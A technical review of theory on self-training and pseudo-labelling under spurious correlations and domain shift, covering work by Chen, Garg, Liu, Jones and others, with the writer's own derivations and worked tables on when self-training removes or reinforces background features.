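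However, the simulation is unusually easy because the noise has the same variance in every direction. The total spread then depends only on the overall length of the weights, not on how they are divided between signal and background. The part of the gradient that acts through the spread therefore multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which rescaling cancels, leaving only the part that increases the signal weight. With unlimited data and small steps, entropy minimization would reach the best classifier from any starting accuracy above 50%. The simulation confirms that the spurious weights can reach zero, but it could not have revealed a higher minimum initial accuracy, since none exists when the variances are equal.

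### What the general theorem leaves open

Theorem 3.1 does not bound the accuracy of the final classifier, and another reviewer of Chen and colleagues' paper called such a bound an important missing component. It would be hard to add because the theorem's conditions do not involve the labels. Chen and colleagues introduce condition 6 as requiring decent accuracy, but formally it requires only confidence, so a classifier with every prediction reversed satisfies it equally well. The same is true if only some of the predictions are reversed, as *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) points out for the true entropy.

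Self-training can fail more subtly when the photographs form clusters unrelated to species. Suppose some were taken by day and others by night, and the two groups look very different. A classifier that separates day from night can have a very low loss and put no weight on any Gaussian feature. It would satisfy the theorem, and self-training could leave it unchanged, with an accuracy of about 50% on species.

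The Gaussian assumption excludes background features that form two clusters, such as water and land in Waterbirds. A classifier that separates those clusters confidently can also have a low loss. The theorem better fits a background feature that varies continuously around a single peak, such as overall brightness. The two-valued background in the previous section did lose weight when the bird's shape decided the label, so self-training can still remove such a feature, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

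Chen and colleagues add that, with random noise in its steps, the algorithm approaches a local minimum of the loss among classifiers that ignore the spurious features. Such a classifier keeps its boundary away from most of the data. Whether that boundary also separates the true classes is an old question about learning from unlabelled data, and answering it would require stronger assumptions about the signal. The question doesn't arise in Theorem 3.2 because there is only one signal feature, so only one direction is left once the background weight is zero.

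### Later proofs

Later work has relaxed several of these assumptions, usually by giving up something else. *Self-training Converts Weak Learners to Strong Learners in Mixture Models* (Frei, Zou and colleagues, 2021) proves that self-training comes within ε of the best possible error for two classes whose noise has the same distribution in every direction but need not be Gaussian. The proof requires about d/ε² unlabelled examples for d features. This agrees with the 1/ε⁴ of Chen and colleagues, because a small spurious weight raises the error only in proportion to its square. The starting classifier can come from anywhere, including another domain, as long as its error is below a constant. For standard Gaussian noise, the paper's formula puts that constant at 0.16% at most, stricter than the 0.77% above. The model's equal noise in every direction excludes a background that varies more than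 the signal. As in the simulation, this makes the case favourable, and with unlimited data any start better than chance should succeed.

Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) take a different approach, which covers deep networks, in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. Their student is trained to fit the pseudo-labels, with a penalty when its prediction changes between an image and slightly altered versions of it. Two images are neighbours if small alterations can make them identical. The main assumption, called *expansion*, is that any small set of images from one class has a neighbourhood within the data at least c times as large, with c above 3. The initial classifier must also be wrong on less than a third of each class. Correctly labelled neighbours then outnumber the mistakes, and the penalty leads the student to correct them. The student's error is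 at most 2/(c − 1) times the initial error, plus a term for images that lie close to another class. With c = 6 and an initial error of 5%, the bound is 2% if the classes are well separated.

Unlike Theorem 3.1, this result bounds the final accuracy and allows the initial classifier to be fairly inaccurate. But it applies to the best solution of the training objective and does not show that gradient descent finds it. Expansion can also fail where the background matters. Suppose half of the waterbirds are on land and the classifier gets 40% of those wrong, as in the Waterbirds example. The mistakes then make up 20% of the class. If no alteration turns land into water, their neighbours can only be waterbirds on land, which make up 50% of the class. The neighbourhood is therefore at most 2.5 times as large as the set of mistakes, which is too small for the assumption to hold. An alteration that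 replaced the background would connect the waterbirds on land to those on water, but cropping or small colour changes would not.

Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, analyse gradient descent on a two-layer nonlinear student network trained on labels from a linear teacher. Each image contains two signal patches, which may be easy or hard, and a patch of noise. The teacher does no better than chance on images that contain only hard signals. They prove that, with enough data, the student reaches near-zero test error while still disagreeing with some of the teacher's labels. In their experiments, training until the student fits every label removes its advantage over the teacher. The theorem also requires a large share of images with both kinds of signal, so that the student can learn the hard ones from correctly labelled examples.

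The teacher's guesses on the hardest images depend on the noise patch, just as its guess about a hidden duck would depend on the background. But in this model each image gets new noise with very many dimensions, so the student finds little in it that repeats, whereas it could learn a water background that appears in many images. Oh and colleagues also draw the teacher's and the student's data from the same distribution, so there is no domain shift.

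Three other recent results address related problems, but none shows that a nonlinear network that has learned a spurious feature in the source will lose it by training on its own predictions in the target. *Confidence-Guided Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, by Heidarizadeh, Awad and colleagues, bounds the pseudo-labelling error in each round when the domain changes in small stages, but a spurious correlation may disappear all at once. Liu and colleagues allow unequal group sizes, but their teacher is fixed and their model is linear. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses how a nonlinear network comes to rely on a spurious feature and derives separate error rates for majority and minority groups, but its network trains on true labels.

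## The threshold between removal and reinforcement

Chen and colleagues assume that the initial classifier already meets certain conditions, and their theorems do not establish when self-training must fail. Garg and colleagues also specify the source domain, so they can calculate the initial classifier exactly and prove one condition for success and another for failure.

### A source where the background is always right

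Their model has several signal coordinates and d_sp spurious ones. The class means lie at +γ and −γ along one direction in the signal coordinates, and the signal coordinates have noise only in the directions perpendicular to it. Every spurious coordinate equals the label (+1 or −1) in the source and is independent Gaussian noise in the target.

Either the signal or the spurious feature alone classifies all the source data correctly, so source accuracy does not determine how the classifier divides its weight between them. Garg and colleagues analyse the classifier that separates the two classes by the greatest distance. Each class mean lies at distance γ from the boundary along the signal direction and √d_sp along the spurious direction, since the spurious feature has d_sp coordinates of size 1. The ratio of signal weight to spurious weight is therefore γ to √d_sp.

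In the target, the signal then contributes ±γ² to the score, and the background adds noise with standard deviation √d_sp·σ_sp. The initial target accuracy is

Φ( γ² / (√d_sp · σ_sp) )

The margin counts twice, because a larger margin both separates the classes better and leads the source classifier to give the signal more weight.

In the paper's running example, γ = 0.5, σ_sp = 1 and d_sp = 20. The expression in brackets is 0.25/4.47 = 0.056, and the accuracy is 52%. When rescaled to unit length, the weight vector has a signal weight of 0.11 and a spurious weight of 0.99. Chen and colleagues' general theorem requires a signal weight of at least 0.5, so it does not apply here. Garg and colleagues argue that this requirement will usually not be met when the source correlation is strong.

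### The two conditions

Self-training proceeds as in the earlier theorems, with unlimited target data. Theorem 2 gives two outcomes:

- If γ < σ_sp/2 and σ_sp ≥ 1, the classifier ends near 50% target accuracy.
- If γ ≥ σ_sp, it ends with near-perfect target accuracy.

This informal version's failure condition differs from the one proved in the appendix, which is σ_sp ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 1/(2√σ_sp). At σ_sp = 1, both conditions require a margin of at most about 0.5, but they diverge as σ_sp grows. At σ_sp = 10, the informal condition covers margins up to 5, while the formal one covers margins only up to 0.16.

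The informal condition cannot hold for every number of spurious features. With σ_sp = 10, γ = 4.9 and a single spurious feature, the source classifier starts at 99% accuracy on the target. The loss then already favours a smaller spurious weight, so self-training improves the classifier although γ is below σ_sp/2. (The informal condition is printed as "1/2σ_sp". Read as 1/(2σ_sp), it would follow from the formal one, but it would no longer depend on the ratio γ/σ_sp, which the paper uses to explain the result.)

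The failure condition is sufficient for failure and the success condition is sufficient for success, although the appendix calls the failure condition "necessary". Neither condition determines the outcome in the cases between them. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that their failure bound is loose. In their simulations, self-training switches abruptly from failure to success as γ/σ_sp increases, while the source classifier's accuracy rises gradually.

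### Where the threshold comes from

A short derivation, which is not in the paper, explains why γ and σ_sp are the quantities to compare. Let a be the signal weight and b the length of the spurious weight vector. A waterbird's score has mean μ = aγ and spread σ = bσ_sp, so the loss is g_σ(μ), the average loss defined earlier. Write g′ and g″ for its first and second derivatives with respect to μ. A gradient step of size η multiplies the weights by

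signal: 1 + η·γ²·A, where A = −g′(μ)/μ

spurious: 1 + η·σ_sp²·B, where B = −g″(μ)

The second line uses the identity ∂g/∂σ = σ·g″.

Suppose the signal weight is small, so that μ is close to zero. The slope of g is zero at μ = 0, so g′(μ) is approximately μ·g″(0), and A and B are both close to −g″(0), which is positive because g peaks at zero. Both weights therefore grow, the signal weight at a rate proportional to γ² and the spurious weight at a rate proportional to σ_sp². Rescaling preserves their ratio, so the feature with more spread in the target gains weight relative to the other.

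In the running example, a step of size 0.1 increases the signal weight by 0.7% and the spurious weight by 2.8%. The classifier already depended almost entirely on the background, and after rescaling it depends on it slightly more.

The same formulas show why γ ≥ σ_sp is enough for success at any later stage. A is the average of −g″ between 0 and μ, and B is the value of −g″ at μ. As μ increases from zero, −g″ falls steadily until it becomes negative, and then stays negative, so A > B for every positive μ. If γ ≥ σ_sp, the signal weight therefore grows faster than the spurious weight at every step, and the ratio keeps moving towards the signal, as long as the starting classifier is better than chance.

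Noise along the signal direction is easy to add. If it is Gaussian with variance v, the signal weight grows at the rate γ²A + vB, and the condition for success from any start above chance becomes

γ² + v ≥ σ_sp²

The left side of this condition is the total variance of the signal feature in the target. The condition always holds in Chen and colleagues' simulation because the noise variances are equal. In Wang and Wibisono's analysis, the same comparison decided the outcome under the loss −s²/2. The loss exp(−|s|) behaves in much the same way when the signal contributes little to the score, and self-training then turns the weights towards the direction in which the target data vary most.

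### Between the bounds

If γ is below σ_sp, the classifier that uses only the background and the one that uses only the signal are both stable, meaning that each returns to its original state after a small disturbance. A tipping point lies between them, and the result depends on which side of it the source classifier starts. d_sp affects the result through this starting point. A larger d_sp means a lower initial signal weight, but it does not change the growth rates for given weights.

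The exact growth rates give the margin at which the outcome switches. The calculations assume small steps and unlimited target data.

| σ_sp | d_sp | Failure proved up to γ = | Outcome switches at γ ≈ | Initial target accuracy at the switch | Success proved from γ = |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.84 | 76% | 1 |
| 1 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.99 | 59% | 1 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16 | 3.2 | 85% | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.16 | 6.0 | 79% | 10 |

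With σ_sp = 1 and 20 spurious features, the success condition is almost exact, and self-training fails in nearly all of the gap between the bounds. With σ_sp = 10 and one spurious feature, it succeeds in most of the gap. For a fixed σ_sp, the switch between success and failure approaches γ = σ_sp as the number of spurious features grows, because the source classifier then starts with almost no weight on the signal.

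The accuracy column also shows that no single initial accuracy separates success from failure. In the second case, a classifier succeeds if its margin is large enough to give it an initial accuracy of 60%, while in the third case a classifier that starts at 80% fails.

Near the threshold, self-training can be very slow to remove the spurious feature. With γ = σ_sp = 1 and d_sp = 20, the first step of size 0.1 reduces the ratio of spurious to signal weight by less than 0.1%. A practitioner who stopped after a few dozen steps would see almost no change, even though the theorem guarantees near-perfect accuracy eventually.

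### Why 59% can be enough when an earlier theorem asks for 99%

In that last case the initial accuracy is Φ(1/√20), or 59%. More spurious features would bring it closer to 50%, and the theorem would still apply. Theorem 3.2 of Chen and colleagues requires an initial accuracy of at least 99.2%. The two results are compatible because Chen and colleagues' condition is only sufficient, and it requires more than a falling ratio.

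Chen and colleagues prove that the gradient step itself shrinks the spurious weight, so they need B to be negative from the start. Garg and colleagues only need the signal weight to grow faster than the spurious weight. In the case that starts at 59%, the gradient step increases both weights by about 3%, the signal weight very slightly more, and the spurious weight falls only after rescaling.

A classifier can meet the accuracy requirement of Chen and colleagues only if the margin γ is at least 2.4 times the largest standard deviation among the spurious features. Every problem that their Theorem 3.2 covers is therefore well inside the region γ ≥ σ_sp, where any initial accuracy above chance would be enough, so the 99.2% accuracy requirement there comes from the method of proof. Initial accuracy becomes a real constraint when the background varies more than the signal, a case Theorem 3.2 does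 not cover.

The comparison between γ and σ_sp depends on the scale of the features. If we halve every spurious coordinate in the running example, in both domains, the spread σ_sp falls from 1 to 0.5, which equals the margin, and the source classifier's accuracy on the target rises from 52% to 59%. Self-training would then succeed instead of failing. In practice, nobody can halve the background features without knowing which they are, but a new representation of the images may have a similar effect even when we don't know.

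### Contrastive pretraining

*Contrastive pretraining* learns features from unlabelled images before any classifier is trained. It randomly alters each image, for example by cropping it or changing its colours, and trains a network to give two altered versions of the same image similar features and different images dissimilar ones. Garg and colleagues pretrain on unlabelled images pooled from both domains, train a linear classifier on the new features with the source labels, and then self-train that classifier on the target.

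The theory uses a linear feature extractor and the Barlow Twins objective, which minimizes the average squared difference between the features of two altered versions of an input. To keep the features from collapsing to a constant, a constraint requires that, over all the altered data, each feature have a mean square of 1 and different features be uncorrelated. The alteration multiplies every coordinate by its own random number between 0 and 1. It treats signal and spurious coordinates alike, so it gives no information about which is which.

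The solution keeps the directions whose variance best survives these alterations. A direction that sums many coordinates that move together is relatively stable, because the independent random factors partly cancel. In the running example, 97% of the variance survives along the spurious direction, 89% along the signal direction, and about 60% along directions that contain only noise. The extractor therefore keeps both the bird and the background, and at this stage the background is slightly more stable.

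The advantage for the signal comes from the constraint, which scales down directions with a large variance. In the pooled data, the background varies partly with the source label and partly at random in the target. The random part adds to its variance without helping to separate the source classes, so the source-trained classifier gives the background less weight. Working through the algebra for the linear model, pretraining multiplies the ratio of signal weight to spurious weight by

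(1 + 4σ_sp²) / (3γ² + 2m)

where m is the mean square of a single signal coordinate. For large σ_sp this agrees with the limit in the paper's appendix. In the running example the factor is 5.4.

A large σ_sp makes self-training on the original features more likely to reinforce the background, but it also makes contrastive pretraining more effective at reducing the background's influence. If the margin is large and σ_sp is small, pretraining can also reduce the relative weight of the signal, but self-training on the original features would succeed without pretraining in that case.

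### How pretraining moves the threshold

The same algebra gives the following values for the running example, which has five signal coordinates. A negative value means that the classifier uses the background slightly in the opposite direction.

| Classifier | Spurious weight divided by signal weight | Target accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Source-trained, original features | 8.9 | 52% |
| The same after self-training | grows without limit | 50% |
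| Source-trained, pretrained features | 1.7 | 62% |
| The same after self-training | −0.09 | over 99.99% |

This matches the pattern in Garg and colleagues' simulations. The source classifier and self-training alone both stay near chance accuracy, with self-training slightly worse. Contrastive pretraining alone reaches intermediate accuracy, and combining it with self-training brings accuracy close to perfect.

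Garg and colleagues describe pretraining as a favourable initialization for self-training, but the higher starting accuracy only partly explains why it helps. On the original features with γ = 0.5 and σ_sp = 1, the threshold is about 92% accuracy, so self-training would make a classifier that starts at 62% rely more on the background.

The outcome changes because self-training also takes its steps in the new features. The classifier with 62% accuracy can be expressed in both representations so that it makes identical predictions. A step of size 0.1 on the original features increases the signal weight by 0.9% and the spurious weight by 3.4%. On the pretrained features, a step of the same size increases them by 15% and 1.6%. Garg and colleagues make a related point when they describe pretraining as magnifying the effective ratio γ/σ_sp. In their simulations, self-training after pretraining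 starts to succeed at a much lower ratio than self-training alone.

Their Theorem 5 describes the pretrained features themselves. Only two of them involve the useful signal direction or the spurious direction. One is a mixture that still contains a substantial amount of background. The other is dominated by the signal, whose coefficient exceeds that of the background by a factor of about (1 + σ_sp²/d_sp)·√d_sp/γ, or 9.4 in the running example. (The exact value there is 8.3.)

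A classifier trained on source labels relies almost entirely on the mixed feature, because that feature separates the source classes by a wide margin. The signal-dominated feature is of little use in the source because its signal and background parts have opposite signs and nearly cancel. In the target, the background no longer follows the label, so the cancellation stops and the signal-dominated feature separates the classes well. Self-training moves the weight onto this feature. In the running example, its weight rises from −0.07 to 0.96, while the mixed feature's weight falls from 1.00 to 0.26. The final classifier still depends slightly on the background because the features are fixed.

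Theorem 7 gives a lower bound of about Φ((1 + σ_sp²/d_sp)·√d_sp/σ_sp) for the final target accuracy. This expression is at least Φ(2), or 97.7%, for any d_sp and σ_sp.

### What the pretraining theorems assume

Both theorems assume that the true signal direction weights every signal coordinate equally. Garg and colleagues call this an alignment between the signal and the augmentations and adopt it for mathematical convenience. It keeps the random scaling from mixing the signal direction with the noise directions. They find the same pattern in simulations where the signal direction is drawn at random, so the assumption is probably not essential.

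The assumption about σ_sp is harder to interpret. Theorem 5 fixes two constants, K₁ and K₂, and sets γ = K₁K₂/σ_sp and d_sp = σ_sp²/K₂², so as σ_sp increases, the margin γ shrinks and the number of spurious features d_sp grows. The theorem holds once σ_sp exceeds a level that the paper does not calculate.

Theorem 7 adds an upper limit on d_sp that depends on the same constants and, through those constants, also limits σ_sp from above. The other requirement is that σ_sp be large, but the paper does not specify how large, so it leaves open for which values both requirements can hold.

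The running example does not satisfy the second requirement. It has 20 spurious features, while the formal requirement allows at most 9.6 for its constants and the informal one allows fewer than two. Garg and colleagues nonetheless substitute the example's values into the bound and obtain near-perfect accuracy. The theorem does not support that figure because its requirement is not met, though the simulation and the direct calculation above do support it.

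An earlier paper, *How Does Contrastive Pre-training Connect Disparate Domains?*, explains contrastive pretraining differently. It treats two images as connected if augmentations can make them look alike. Features learned through contrastive pretraining can transfer from source to target even when the two domains end up far apart in feature space.

Garg and colleagues argue that theories of this kind need two images from the same domain but different classes to be more strongly connected than two images that differ in both domain and class, and that this assumption fails in their model. In their source domain, the background always has the same sign as the label, and multiplying it by a positive number does not change the sign, so a source waterbird never comes to resemble a source landbird. A target landbird has a random background, so it can come to resemble a source waterbird. Classifiers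 trained on the pretrained features therefore do not transfer perfectly, which leaves errors for self-training to correct.

The benefit of combining self-training with contrastive pretraining depends on the domain shift. In one simulation, Garg and colleagues drew 100 labelled and 50,000 unlabelled examples from the target distribution, and self-training added little or nothing after contrastive pretraining. Because the labels came from the target, training the first classifier did not favour features that work only in the source, so self-training had no such features to remove. Garg and colleagues report the same difference between settings with and without shift on eight image datasets.

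### When the network can memorize its labels

All these results concern linear classifiers on fixed features. Garg and colleagues repeated the simulation with a feature extractor that had one hidden layer of 500 units and found the same pattern, as long as the features stayed fixed during self-training.

The result changed when self-training also updated the feature extractor. With a finite sample, the network could memorize confident but wrong pseudo-labels, and target accuracy fell below that of contrastive pretraining alone. The paper reports this drop as more than 10% in the main text but more than 7% in the appendix. Garg and colleagues suggest that the memorized errors strengthen the spurious part of the features.

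They then added three common precautions: the student trained only on confident pseudo-labels, saw a different alteration of each input from the one used to produce the label, and continued to train on labelled source data. With these precautions, self-training improved on contrastive pretraining by more than 20%. Because they were applied together, the experiment does not establish how much each contributed. It does show that, without such precautions, a flexible network can reinforce its own mistakes even in a representation where the linear theory predicts success.

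## A fixed teacher, a new student and unequal group sizes

In the self-training loops covered so far, the student usually starts from the teacher's weights and later supplies its own labels. In *weak-to-strong generalization*, the teacher labels the data once, and a different pretrained model with better features learns from those labels. This is still self-training in the broad sense, but without further rounds, relabelling can neither compound mistakes nor correct them.

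Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) study this setting because future models may become too capable for people to supervise accurately, and a weak model can stand in for the human supervisor in experiments today. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, they found that the student often ends up worse than its teacher under distribution shift.

In *Virtues and Pitfalls of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lei separates two reasons why a student might beat its teacher. The student may express something that the teacher cannot, as in the nonlinear network of Oh and colleagues. Alternatively, both models may be able to express the right answer, but the student needs less data to find it. Liu and colleagues study the second case and how it depends on group sizes.

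### What "spurious correlation" means here

In this regression task, the label is a weighted sum of d_z signal features plus noise of variance σ_y². A separate set of group features has variance σ_ξ² in every direction, with mean zero in the majority group and a nonzero mean in the minority group. In Liu and colleagues' example of cows and camels, the signal features describe the animal and the group features indicate whether its background is typical. The minority makes up a fraction η_ℓ of the n labelled examples, η_u of the N unlabelled examples and η_t of the test data. Setting η_t to ½ gives a balanced test set, and setting it to 1 gives the error on the minority alone.

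In this model the group features are independent of the label everywhere, including in the labelled data. "Spurious correlation" here refers to unequal group sizes, so no feature loses its link with the label between source and target. Liu and colleagues prove in their appendix that with unlimited labels the teacher would learn the correct function whatever the value of η_ℓ. Their theorem is therefore about *estimation error*, which comes from a limited number of noisy labels. More labels would not help in the same way in the source domain of Garg and colleagues, where the background always equals the label.

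Group sizes matter because the teacher's features mix signal and group. The teacher uses each signal feature alone and multiplied by each of p_T − 1 group features, for p_T·d_z features in total. The products let it treat the same animal differently on different backgrounds. The correct weights on these products are zero, but label noise makes the fitted weights nonzero, and the resulting errors are largest on backgrounds that are rare in the labelled data. The student's features have the same form, but with p_S smaller than p_T, so they mix signal and group less. Both models use *ridgeless regression*, which is least squares without a penalty. If several solutions fit equally well, it chooses the one with the smallest weights.

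### The theorem

Let μ_T and μ_S be the difference between the two group means as it appears in the teacher's and the student's group features. The matrix Ξ measures how much those two sets of features overlap, and p_TS is 1 plus the sum of its squared entries. It equals 1 if there is no overlap and p_S if the overlap is complete. As the numbers of features and examples grow in proportion, the expected errors (beyond the unavoidable label noise) approach

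teacher: σ_y²·(d_z/n) · [ p_T + (η_t − η_ℓ)²·‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² ]

student: σ_y²·(d_z/n) · [ p_TS + ‖(η_u − η_ℓ)·μ_T + (η_t − η_u)·Ξμ_S‖²/σ_ξ² + a term proportional to d_z/N ]

Both errors scale with the label noise and fall as the teacher gets more labels. In each bracket, the first term is the error due to estimating many weights from noisy labels, and the second is the error due to group imbalance. The third term in the student's error vanishes with enough unlabelled data.

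If η_u = η_ℓ, the student's imbalance term is (η_t − η_ℓ)²·‖Ξμ_S‖²/σ_ξ². Liu and colleagues conclude that the student then always improves on its teacher, given enough pseudo-labels. This conclusion depends on ‖Ξμ_S‖ ≤ ‖μ_T‖, which holds if the student's features separate the groups no more strongly than the teacher's do, but the definitions do not require this. If the teacher's features carry no information about the group and partly overlap with student features that do, the student can be worse than the teacher even when η_u = η_ℓ.

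If the shares differ, the student may not beat the teacher even with unlimited unlabelled data. Suppose that p_T = 2, that the two models share no group features, that ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² = 20 and that the test set is balanced. A teacher trained with η_ℓ = 0.4 has a bracket of 2 + 0.1² × 20 = 2.2. The student's bracket is 1 if η_u is also 0.4. If η_u is 0.1, it rises to 1 + 0.3² × 20 = 2.8, so the student does worse than the teacher. For η_ℓ = 0.4 and η_u = 0.1, this happens whenever ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² exceeds 12.5·(p_T − 1).

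The teacher is most accurate at the average background of its labelled set, just as a fitted regression line is most accurate near the average of its data. A student that shares none of the teacher's group features cannot reproduce how the teacher's errors vary with the background, so it learns the teacher's behaviour at the average background of the *unlabelled* set. The further this average is from the labelled set's average, the less accurate the labels the student effectively learns from, and the error grows with (η_u − η_ℓ)².

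If the models share group features, the best η_u can move away from η_ℓ. In simulations with η_ℓ = 0.1 and a balanced test set, the best η_u rose from 0.10 to 0.34 as the student's features separated the groups more strongly.

### A shifted average or two groups

The formulas are inconsistent if η is the size of a group. The error on a mixture has to be the average of the errors on its parts. But for a teacher trained on balanced data, the formulas give a bracket of p_T + ‖μ_T‖²/(4σ_ξ²) on either the majority or the minority alone, and only p_T on an equal mixture of the two.

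The discrepancy comes from the proof, which uses η²·μμᵀ where a mixture of two groups would give η·μμᵀ. The formulas describe a single population of backgrounds whose average moves as η changes. The simulations agree with the formulas, so presumably they also used one shifted population.

The calculation can be repeated for two actual groups. If the student's group features neither overlap with the teacher's nor distinguish the groups, the brackets on a balanced test set become

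teacher: p_T + 2·(½ − η_ℓ)²·M/D

student: 1 + (η_u − η_ℓ)²·M/D

where M = ‖μ_T‖²/σ_ξ² and D = 1 + η_ℓ·(1 − η_ℓ)·M. The table compares the two versions for M = 20 and p_T = 2, with unlimited unlabelled data.

| η_ℓ | η_u | Published formula: teacher | Published formula: student | Two groups: teacher | Two groups: student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.20 | 1.00 | 2.07 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 2.20 | 2.80 | 2.07 | 1.31 |
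| 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.05 | 1.00 | 6.15 | 1.00 |
| 0.05 | 0.5 | 6.05 | 5.05 | 6.15 | 3.08 |

The gain is still largest when the shares match and still shrinks in proportion to (η_u − η_ℓ)². But the failure in the second row disappears. With no overlap and a balanced test set, the student beats the teacher for every combination of η_ℓ and η_u up to ½. The student can still fail when the features overlap. Both versions omit the extra error that least squares makes when n is not much larger than the number of features, so they are most accurate when labels are plentiful.

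### Why balanced unlabelled data may not help

In the last two rows of the table, the teacher is trained on 5% minority examples, as in Waterbirds. In both versions of the calculation, a student trained on balanced unlabelled data beats this teacher. But it does much worse than a student whose unlabelled data is as imbalanced as the teacher's, even though the test set is balanced.

In 2020, Chen and colleagues advised practitioners to collect large, diverse datasets and self-train on them. Their advice concerns a different error and a different procedure from this result. Their classifier starts out relying on a correlation that is real in the source data but absent from the target, and it updates its labels after every step, so diverse target data can help correct that reliance.

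A fixed teacher never revises its labels, so adding images with unusual backgrounds mainly adds images that it labels poorly. More unlabelled data of the same composition still helps, because it reduces the term proportional to d_z/N. The advice to use a large unlabelled set therefore applies in both settings, but whether the set should also be diverse depends on whether the labels can improve during training. Neither theory covers the common practical case of a teacher that has learned a real source correlation and labels the target data only once.

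Balanced data is not always best, even with true labels. *How does promoting the minority fraction affect generalization?* (2024) reports that a larger minority share can have opposite effects on different datasets. In *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026), two-layer models on small synthetic tasks almost never learned the intended rule when a shortcut feature agreed with the label only as often as chance. On one task, imbalance in either direction raised the success rate to between 80% and 93%. The paper's explanation is that minority examples supply most of the gradient once the model fits the majority through the shortcut. This requires correct minority labels, which are the ones a biased teacher is most likely to get wrong.

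### Experiments on four image datasets

Liu and colleagues tested their predictions on classification with five pretrained image networks: ResNet-18, CLIP, ConvNeXt, DINOv2 and MAE. They formed ten teacher–student pairs from these, with the more accurate network on each dataset as the student. They froze the networks' features and trained only the final classification layer, which keeps the experiments close to the linear theory.

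The datasets were Waterbirds, BFFHQ (faces, with age and gender correlated), ImageNet-9 (nine kinds of object on matching or random backgrounds) and BG-COCO, which Liu and colleagues made by placing cats mostly in indoor scenes and dogs mostly in outdoor ones. The original minority shares are 5%, 0.5%, 0% and 5%, respectively. For each dataset, they built an imbalanced training pool, a balanced training pool and a balanced test set. They kept the teacher's labelled data fixed and varied the minority share of the unlabelled data, holding its size constant.

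The table counts the pairs that moved in the predicted direction. ImageNet-9 has no clearly defined worst group.

| Dataset | Balanced teacher: gain rose with η_u (average / worst group) | Imbalanced teacher: gain fell as η_u rose to ½ (average / worst group) |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 / 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 / 8 of 10 |
| BFFHQ | 10 of 10 / 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 / 7 of 10 |
| BG-COCO | 9 of 10 / 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 / 7 of 10 |
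| ImageNet-9 | 7 of 10 / – | 9 of 10 / – |

Since the teacher stays the same within each comparison, a smaller gain means a less accurate student. With an imbalanced teacher, switching to balanced unlabelled data therefore lowered the student's average accuracy in 32 of 40 cases and its worst-group accuracy in 22 of 30. The 40 cases are not independent, because the ten pairs share only five networks, but the pattern appears on every dataset.

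The experiments support the practical warning better than they support the theorem's explanation. The share of wrong labels alone would predict much the same result for an imbalanced teacher. If the teacher labels 95% of usual images and 65% of unusual ones correctly, 6.5% of its labels are wrong when unusual images make up 5% of the data, and 20% when they make up half. These mistakes may come from a correlation the teacher learned in its labelled data, which the theorem's model does not contain.

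### Retraining on confident examples

Liu and colleagues also propose a remedy for mismatched shares. After the student has trained on all the pseudo-labels, they select the unlabelled images on which it is most confident and retrain it on the teacher's labels for those images. The retraining uses *generalized cross-entropy*,

(1 − P^q) / q

where P is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's label. As q approaches zero this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy, −log P. A larger q reduces the influence of labels that the student considers unlikely. With q = 0.7, a label to which the student gives a probability of 1% pulls on its score with about 4% of the force it would have under ordinary cross-entropy.

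They tested the remedy with an imbalanced teacher and balanced unlabelled data, and with a balanced teacher and imbalanced unlabelled data. Average accuracy improved in 67 of 70 combinations of dataset, pair and setting, and all three exceptions had an imbalanced teacher. The mean relative improvement over the student before retraining was 7.0% on Waterbirds, 4.3% on BFFHQ, 7.5% on BG-COCO and 11.7% on ImageNet-9. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose by a relative 32% with the imbalanced teacher and 10% with the balanced one.

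With an imbalanced teacher, most of the benefit came from selecting images. Using all the images lowered average accuracy by 2.7 to 5.1 percentage points, depending on the dataset, while going back to ordinary cross-entropy lowered it by 0.5 to 1.0. With a balanced teacher, the two components contributed more equally.

Plots of the student's confidence show that, with an imbalanced teacher and balanced unlabelled data, the highest-confidence images came almost entirely from the majority group. Both models nearly always labelled these images correctly. Keeping only the confident images therefore makes a balanced dataset imbalanced, which should help according to the theory, but it also removes most of the wrong labels. The experiment doesn't separate these two effects. Removing wrong labels while holding the group shares fixed could separate them.

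The size of the improvement also depends on tuning. Liu and colleagues searched over up to 14 combinations of q and the fraction of images kept, and set aside a fifth of the balanced test pool for validation when they needed it. The algorithm uses no group labels, but if the balanced validation images guided the choice of settings, the tuning used labelled target data, which a practitioner may not have.

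### When high confidence is a safe filter

A confidence filter helps only if confident labels are more often correct, and this can be true on average but false within a group. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied classifiers that decline to answer when their confidence is below a threshold. They give each prediction a signed confidence, positive if correct and negative if wrong. They assume that a group's signed confidences have a symmetric distribution that meets a mild condition on its shape, as Gaussians do. They then prove that raising the threshold never lowers the group's accuracy if it starts at 50% or above, and never increases it if it starts below 50%.

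Suppose half the images come from a majority group that the classifier labels with 98% accuracy, and the signed confidence is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. The table shows two possible minority groups, one that starts at 69% accuracy and one at 40%.

| Confidence threshold | Accuracy, minority starting at 69% | That minority's share of the images kept | Accuracy, minority starting at 40% |
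|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 82% | 31% | 32% |
| 2 | 91% | 13% | 23% |

In the first case, the labels improve, but almost no minority images remain in the training set. With a fixed, imbalanced teacher, losing them may be acceptable or even useful. In the second case, the few minority images that remain are mostly mislabelled.

On CelebA, Jones and colleagues found that the worst group's accuracy started below 50% and fell as the threshold rose. On Waterbirds, it started above 50%, but the group's confidence distribution had a longer tail of confident mistakes, and its accuracy first rose and then fell. When they used group labels to train models to perform similarly on every group, the filter helped the worst group on all five of their datasets. The filter is therefore safest on models that are already about equally accurate on every group.

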